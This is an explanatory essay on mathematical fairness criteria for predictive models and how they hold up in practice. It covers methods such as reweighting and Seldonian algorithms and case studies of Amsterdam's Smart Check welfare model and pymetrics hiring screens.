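Hedden and the critics who emphasise background injustice disagree less in practice than in their arguments. Hedden compares a predictive model to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. A city could exempt poor drivers, which would complicate the charge, or keep the charge and cut their taxes. Hedden would prefer the tax cut. Likewise, he would prefer to make a model's predictions fair and correct social injustice by other means. But local officials who choose a risk score can't change national tax or criminal law, and the people who can may refuse. Hedden accepts that in some such cases there is good reason to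 modify or abandon even a model that is fair in itself.

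## What does a mathematical guarantee of fairness guarantee?

A lender and its critics might agree that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called this criterion *equal opportunity*. When a flag means refusal, equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, while equal opportunity requires only equal false positive rates.

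Developers can enforce a fairness criterion by changing the training data, the objective or the trained model's decisions. Some methods come with a proof that the result will meet the chosen criterion. The proofs are usually sound, but they rest on assumptions about the labels and the people the model will be used on.

### Three ways to enforce a criterion

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a simple way to change the data. Each record gets the weight

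P(outcome) × P(group) / P(outcome and group),

which makes repayment and group membership statistically unrelated. Suppose a lender has 1,000 records, half from each group.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Group A, defaulted | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Group B, repaid | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Group B, defaulted | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each group repaid. The learning algorithm then trains as usual, except that a mistake about a defaulter in group A counts twice.

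*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) notes that reweighting does well on standard tests but does not guarantee fairness, because it ignores the inputs. For example, income might perfectly separate repayers from defaulters in group A, while no input helps predict repayment in group B. The most accurate model would then accept only the 60% of group A who repay but everyone in group B, because each member of group B is more likely than not to repay.

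One method alters the data as little as possible to make them "ideal", meaning that the most accurate model is exactly fair however the user weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose the only input is a credit score, and within each group repayers' scores follow one bell curve and defaulters' scores follow another. The data are ideal for equal opportunity if the groups have the same base rate, the same ratio between the spreads of the two curves, and the same distance between the curves in standard deviations. The proof covers the most accurate model when it is applied to people whose scores follow the altered curves, but real applicants' scores may still follow the original ones.

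A developer can instead change the objective, so that training minimises errors subject to a limit on the gap between groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, do this with a game between two programs:

1. The Learner trains a model that makes as few errors as possible.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the worst violation, which it measures as the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the size of the group.
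3. If the violation exceeds the limit, the Auditor adds a penalty for it to the Learner's objective.
4. The Learner trains again, and the two programs repeat the process many times.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game quickly gets close to the most accurate mixture that stays within the limit. The proof assumes that both programs solve their tasks perfectly, which no known fast algorithm can always do.

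The third option leaves the model alone and gives each group its own threshold. To achieve equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues' method works roughly like this:

1. For each group, calculate what share of the repayers every possible threshold would accept.
2. Choose a target, such as 70%, and find the threshold in each group that reaches it.
3. Calculate the lender's profit at those thresholds.
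4. Try other targets and keep the most profitable one.

Equalised odds also requires the lender to accept the same share of defaulters in each group. Often no single threshold per group equalises both this share and the share of repayers accepted, so the lender may need two thresholds for a group, with a lottery for applicants who score between them.

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

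| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white applicants who would not default. Equalised odds costs the lender money because its scores are less accurate for some groups, and it has to predict as poorly for everyone as it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the lender now loses money through its poor predictions and has a reason to collect better data. They also proved that if the original score is the best possible one, no other method of meeting the criterion can do better than theirs. However, a lender has to know an applicant's race to use a threshold for that race, which may be illegal.

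They warn against treating success in meeting a fairness criterion as a "proof of fairness", and construct two imaginary cases to show why. In one, the best score uses a fact that merely reveals race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race but does affect repayment. The statistics relating score, race and repayment are identical in both cases, so no criterion based only on those three can distinguish them.

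### Guarantees with high probability

A model that meets a criterion on its training data may fail it on new applicants. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed algorithms to limit this risk, which they called Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of unfairness, g, which is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated chance of failure, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

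Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm produces from it. The user doesn't need to know how to build a fair model. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a website about the method, someone could type in a rule that the false negative rates for men and women must differ by at most 0.1.

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a candidate model that it predicts will pass a test, and the second to run that test. If the test doesn't give enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

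Suppose the lender allows a gap of five percentage points between two groups' false positive rates, and the second part of the data contains *n* repayers from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true gap is within

2 × √( ln(4/δ) / (2*n*) )

of the observed gap with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and *n* is 1,000, this margin is 9.4 points, so even a candidate with an observed gap of one point would fail. With 10,000 repayers from each group the margin is 3.0 points, and the same candidate would pass.

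The probability in the guarantee refers to chance variation in which data are collected. If many lenders drew separate datasets from the same population and ran the algorithm, no more than about 5% of them should end up with a model that breaks the limit. This doesn't mean that the model treats 95% of applicants fairly. A run that returns no model also counts as a success, so if only a tenth of the lenders got a model, up to half of those models could break the limit without violating the guarantee.

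Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the two errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05. The second test was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five fairness criteria tested, while two existing fairness programs each failed at least one.

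These results support the method, but the guarantee requires the training data to be a random sample of the people the model will be used on. Some versions also make assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true, such as that the average of a finite sample follows a bell curve exactly. Thomas and colleagues call these versions *quasi-Seldonian*.

### Verifying a finished model

Formal verification proves that a fixed program has some property for every possible input. A lender might use it to prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. The proof is easy for a model that adds up points. If sex can alter the total by at most two points, only applicants within two points of the threshold could be affected, and the verifier can check whether any possible applicant falls in that range.

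Neural networks are harder to verify. In a common design, each internal unit is either on or off, and the network reduces to a simple formula for each pattern of on and off units. Fifty units can have up to 2<sup>50</sup> patterns, about a million billion. Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, but they still can't verify some large networks.

A proof of this kind needs no assumptions about labels or about who will apply, but it may prove very little. The earlier postcode model would pass a test for race, even though it refused Black applicants far more often than white ones. Proving statistical parity would require knowing how common each kind of applicant is in each group, and proving equalised odds would also require knowing which of them would repay.

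### Perfect results on the wrong labels

In the earlier policing example, two groups of 1,000 people each contained 200 offenders, but the police recorded 50 in group A and 100 in group B. Suppose one predictor flags exactly the people the police recorded, and another flags exactly the people who offended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor that matches the records** | | |
| False positive rate, judged by the records | 0% | 0% |
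| False negative rate, judged by the records | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, judged by actual offences | 75% | 50% |
| **Predictor that matches actual offences** | | |
| False positive rate, judged by the records | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| False negative rate, judged by the records | 0% | 0% |

The first predictor has no measured error and meets equalised odds exactly, but it is twice as likely to list an offender in group B as one in group A. The second makes no mistakes, yet an auditor relying on the records would conclude that it violates equalised odds. A Seldonian algorithm's safety test would have the same problem, however many such records it used.

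The perfect predictor does pass one test, that of flagging the same share of recorded offenders in both groups, because it flags all of them. If the police miss offenders at random, the ones they record are typical of the rest, so a comparison among recorded offenders remains informative. Blum and Stangl (2019) used this property in *Recovering from Biased Data* to show that a fairness constraint can sometimes make a model more accurate.

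### When a constraint corrects biased data

Blum and Stangl consider data that are accurate for a larger group A but biased against a smaller group B. Suppose the best possible lending rule would accept 90 applicants from group B, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would default. If the records omit two thirds of the repayers, the data contain 20 repayers and 30 defaulters, so an algorithm that minimises errors on these data will refuse all such applicants.

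Equal opportunity prevents this. Refusing every repayer in group B would require the lender to refuse every repayer in group A too, which would cause many errors in the larger and accurate part of the data. The rule with the fewest errors that satisfies the constraint is then the one that was best all along. For missing repayers, Blum and Stangl proved that this happens whenever

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*((1 − *η*)*β* − *η*) > 0,

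where *r* is group B's share of the population, *η* is the error rate of the best rule and *β* is the share of group B's repayers who remain in the data. In the example, *η* and *β* are both a third. If group B is a quarter of the population, the left-hand side is 0.22, so the constraint works.

They also considered data in which some of group B's repayers are mislabelled. The table shows which methods can recover the best rule, given suitable values of *r* and *η*.

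| Method | Missing people | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity as a constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds as a constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

When repayers in group B are mislabelled as defaulters, equalised odds fails because accepting them counts as a mistake, so the best rule appears to make too many mistakes in that group. Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the recorded repayment rate. Suppose group B has 30 repayers and 90 defaulters, but the records mislabel half the repayers and omit two thirds of the defaulters. The records then show 15 repayers and 45 defaulters, 15 of whom actually repaid. The repayment rate is still one in four, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels remain.

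Statistical parity fails when people are missing from the data. If a perfect rule accepts half of each group, but half of group B's repayers are missing, the rule accepts half of group A and only a third of group B in the data. Parity requires equal acceptance rates, so it excludes the perfect rule. Blum and Stangl suggest that parity also fails when the only problem is wrong labels. That seems to be a mistake, since relabelling people doesn't remove them, and the best rule would still accept half of each group.

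Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it needs strong assumptions. The two groups must have equal base rates, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, its errors must be random, and the bias must affect group B's repayers at random. The proof also assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, provided that the best model is itself fair and is robust in a technical sense. In the policing example, the records of both groups are incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply.

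### A different population

Even with correct labels, a bound proved for one population need not hold for another. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses 5% of the salaried applicants who would repay and 30% of the freelancers who would, in both groups. When the lender tests it, 20% of the repayers in each group are freelancers, so both groups have a false positive rate of

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

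Some years later, 60% of the repayers in group B are freelancers, while group A hasn't changed. Group B's rate is now

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

The gap has grown from nothing to ten percentage points, although the model is the same and the original proof was correct.

Mathematicians can extend a guarantee to populations that are close to the original. If the mix of repayers in each group shifts by no more than 5%, each group's false positive rate can change by at most five points, and the gap between two groups can grow by at most ten. But the lender would have to justify the 5% limit before it knew who would apply. It can also keep testing the model on recent loans, but it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default, and it won't learn what refused applicants would have done.

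### Groups within groups

A fairness guarantee covers only the groups that somebody listed. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which race and sex are independent and each divides the population in half. A model selects all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. It satisfies a guarantee of equal selection rates by race and by sex, because it selects half of each race and half of each sex, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

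| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy statistical parity for race and for sex yet never select a Black woman or a white man. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites evidence that common methods, including reweighting and adjusting decisions after training, often satisfy a criterion for each trait separately while violating it substantially for combinations of traits.

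Listing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a large family of subgroups is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no fast solution in the worst case. But ordinary learning algorithms often work well on that problem in practice, so they can also serve as the Auditor.

The researchers tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define subgroups by any weighted combination of 18 characteristics, mostly racial. The game produced models ranging from one with an error rate of about 12% and a violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 21% and no violation that the Auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time, so even the strictest model was useful. But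 the Auditor was an approximation and could have missed a subgroup. The researchers also measured the results on the training data.

Small subgroups also get weaker protection, because the measure multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size. Under a limit of 0.005, a subgroup whose members without the outcome make up 1% of the population could have a false positive rate 50 percentage points above the average. Some allowance for size is necessary, since results for a few people may be due to chance, but it leaves the smallest minorities with little assurance. Constraints can also do harm directly, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which they make some subgroups significantly worse off.

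### What happens after the decision

Most criteria compare groups at the moment of decision, but a loan also changes the borrower's finances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this using the same credit data as Hardt and colleagues. They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the average change is

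75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only when *p* is above 80%. Applicants between 67% and 80% would benefit on average from loans that the bank refuses, and a fairness criterion that gets them those loans helps them. But lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying would lower their scores by 15 points on average.

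In the simulation of this bank, statistical parity led to so many risky loans that the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their average score as maximising profit, and did not lower it. When the bank instead lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it lent more cautiously, and neither criterion lowered the average.

Statistical parity caused harm partly because Black people made up only 18% of the simulated population. The bank could equalise lending rates by making more loans to the smaller group or by giving up profitable loans to the larger one, and making more loans was cheaper. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can also cause harm by encouraging too many loans, and that in some circumstances it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

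They also found that the criteria, which push the bank to lend more, are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, because it is then refusing people who would have benefited from a loan. This is a strong argument for constraints where the records understate a group's abilities. The model is limited, however, because it covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average.

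Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could directly raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed loss of profit. To do this, the bank would need an accurate forecast of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that requires a new model to meet conditions on such effects. The method uses data on the consequences of an earlier model's decisions, so someone must already have used a model on real people.

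## What happened when fairness was engineered into systems used on real people?

Developers of real systems can rarely be sure that their labels are right or that the people a model is used on will resemble those in its training data. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and the American company pymetrics built models that screened job applicants for large employers. Both tested their models for bias before using them, and outsiders later obtained enough data to check the results.

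### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. Payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real errors, and avoid bias.

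They had good reason to worry about bias. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of childcare benefit applicants, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam was unusually open about its own system, Smart Check. It gave journalists the code and ran their tests on the city's data, and the journalists published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored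 above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The label recorded whether past staff had found a case "investigation worthy", and the training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. A "false positive" in its tests was therefore a flag that one investigator disagreed with but another might have accepted. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice.

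The city consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded officials to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it asked them to end the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the project.

### Choosing whose mistakes to equalise

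Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Not worth investigating, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. The last row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

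The city decided to equalise the second row, which it called the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same amount of that harm. They rejected the last row because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is less common in research than the false positive rate, and the two can lead to different results. If *p* is the share of a group that is worth investigating, then

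false positive share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had adjusted the model so that it wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have wrongly flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The city's criterion equalises the percentage of each group that is wrongly flagged, but an honest applicant from the group with the higher base rate is still more likely to be wrongly flagged.

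### The first model and its correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

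The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they adopt a model. They showed the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, so that mistakes about some records counted for more than mistakes about others. On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

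The developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the city's register entry. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the bias the developers had set out to remove. Investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

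The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Ending the pilot protected applicants from a model that the city couldn't defend. It also returned them to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that this was also a decision, though it didn't look like one. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Nobody can say whether the caseworkers would have done better on the pilot's applications, because Smart Check had replaced their screening.

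### What remains unexplained

Lighthouse Reports has a convincing explanation for the excess of flags, which is that the threshold was too low. Suppose that 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, compared with 50% in the training data, and that the two sets of people were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27, in the training data. Among real applicants the odds would be

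1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. The model would have sent people to an investigator when there was a nine in ten chance that they had done nothing to deserve it. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

A low threshold doesn't explain why the nationality bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know why it did. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. The pilot's biases against women and Dutch nationals matched those of the caseworkers, but this could be a coincidence.

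Chance could account for some of the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged only about 18 more women than men, a gap that chance alone would produce fairly often. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a less plausible explanation.

The records also have gaps. The city couldn't reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its own bias report. Because of privacy law, Lighthouse Reports received only totals for each group, so it couldn't look at individual applications.

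A similar reversal appears in hiring research. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Sariola and colleagues adjusted data on age discrimination until each group had the same base rate, and models trained on the adjusted data looked unbiased. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a 10% disparity reappeared, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but the city's labels were subjective enough to make it possible.

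### Does fixing one criterion always worsen another?

After the reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shrank, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more accurate, and a model that flags fewer of these applicants will probably keep the clearest cases, raising the accuracy of their flags further.

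Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The impossibility theorems prove the weaker claim that an imperfect model can't fully meet certain fairness criteria together when base rates differ. A model that is far from meeting any of them can still improve on several at once.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B have the outcome. A poor model correctly flags 400 people in A and 160 in B, and wrongly flags 300 in A and 40 in B. A better model correctly flags the same people but wrongly flags only 100 in A.

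| Gap between the groups | Poor model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50 points | 30 points |
| False positive rate | 55 points | 15 points |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 23 points | 0 points |

All three gaps shrink, and the false negative rates stay equal. Amsterdam might not have been able to build such a model from 15 inputs and a subjective label, but a city that believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try.

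### The four-fifths rule

In American hiring, developers usually start from a regulatory test called the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, the procedure may have an *adverse impact* on that group and deserves a closer look.

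If an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the limit. Investigators also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Selecting five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants gives a ratio of 0.6, but changing a single decision would change that ratio a lot. The same selection rates among thousands of applicants would be hard to attribute to chance.

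The rule is a looser version of statistical parity, and it can miss large differences. If an employer passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which satisfies the rule even though the second group fails five times as often.

Neither a low ratio nor a high one settles whether there was illegal discrimination. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as the law and building it into popular fairness software. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) add that such tests create new problems when developers use them as training targets, because people can then game them. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, warns that developers may focus on passing the test and neglect whether the model picks good workers.

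### How pymetrics built and tested its models

Applicants screened by pymetrics played online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk, trust and planning. For each job, pymetrics asked at least 50 of the employer's current staff, preferably strong performers, to play the same games. It then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The label was whether someone belonged to this group of employees, which was a proxy for whether an applicant would do the job well.

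Pymetrics tested its models for bias on a separate "bias group", typically of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. If any demographic group's pass rate was below four fifths of the highest, the company looked for another version of the model. It said it would not release a model that failed.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how researchers at Northeastern University checked this process in 2020. They read the source code and the records of seven completed projects, including the full data for one. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also fed the system distorted data about an employer's staff, but they couldn't get it to produce a biased model that would pass the test. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

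The company paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors took sensible precautions, such as collecting the money before they delivered their findings and keeping the right to publish unfavourable results. The audit's agreed scope was a greater limitation. It excluded whether the four-fifths rule was a good standard, whether the games predicted job performance, and how models performed on real applicants after release. The company said it checked released models itself and replaced any that failed.

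Wilson and colleagues cautioned that the bias group, made up of past applicants who had volunteered their race and sex, might not resemble the people who would apply for a particular job.

### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined what happened after release in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). The company gave them records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, and could not veto their findings. They counted an applicant as selected if the model recommended them, since employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

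Every racial group passed the four-fifths rule when all the applications were pooled. Each position was then tested separately, except positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
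| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction that should keep these to about 5% of the positions they flag. Without it, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions instead of 82.

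The 82 positions were popular, with nearly 490 Black applications each, so a tenth of the positions drew a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A gap is also easier to distinguish from chance when a position has many applications, so the test may have missed similar gaps in positions with fewer. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

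Some accounts confuse applications with applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, because they had to leave out many positions and applicants. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from people who don't.

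### One test or a thousand?

The researchers say the results differ because pooling hides gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose an employer has two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
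| Both jobs together | 47.5% | 50% | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, but the average across jobs looks fine. The warehouse model's more favourable results for Black applicants don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants and another accepts 20%, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the harder job and 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the easier one, the pooled acceptance rates are 32% for Black applicants and 68% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.47.

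Testing each position separately avoids both problems and fits the Uniform Guidelines' job-by-job approach, but positions with few applicants yield unreliable ratios. The researchers also compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and when numbers are small, some group will usually do best by luck. This helps explain why the average ratio across positions was 0.84 for Black applicants, lower than the pooled 0.90, and why even white applicants averaged only 0.96.

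Auditors face the same choice when they decide how finely to divide the applicants. When the researchers considered race and sex together, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. Pymetrics had not aimed to protect such combined groups, and the 2020 audit left them out because the EEOC did not require companies to test for adverse impact on them.

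Pooling explains why earlier results looked better, but not why models that had passed a bias test later failed in use. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the company had developed each model, but a likely cause is a mismatch between the group used to test for bias and the real applicants, since no group chosen in advance will exactly match the people who later apply. If so, the models failed in the same way as a fairness guarantee that no longer holds in a new population.

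The researchers also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Adverse impact alone doesn't make a model illegal. The four-fifths rule has no legal force outside the United States, and many of the applicants lived in other countries.

### Would human recruiters have done better?

A direct comparison with human recruiters is impossible because no group of them judged the same applicants. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that employers in that experiment discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions.

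That is lower than the 10.6% for pymetrics, but the figures measure different things. Kline and colleagues made the applications equally strong, so a gap meant the employer had reacted to the name. In the pymetrics data, the groups may have played the games differently for many reasons. Some of the companies in the experiment probably used software too.

Applicants screened by pymetrics models were rejected from every position they applied to more often than chance would predict. A typical model rejected about 42% of applicants, so if each decision were independent, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. That group is small, but the pattern held for every number of applications. In the experiment by Kline and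 colleagues, by contrast, rejections by different companies were no more correlated than chance would predict.

The likely reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so many models assessed an applicant on the same data. A human recruiter may be prejudiced, but a recruiter at another company will make a separate judgement. The models did not agree completely, and when the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. However, the applicants would have had to find and apply for the jobs those models screened for.

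### The law in late 2026

In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact and the business-necessity defence into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The disparate-impact provision is still in force, but the federal government has been withdrawing from enforcing it since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in 2025.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines and the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, a group of former equal-employment officials replied that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate-impact provisions for many years without finding a conflict with the Constitution. They also objected to the Office's view that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related",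 which would make those procedures much harder to challenge.

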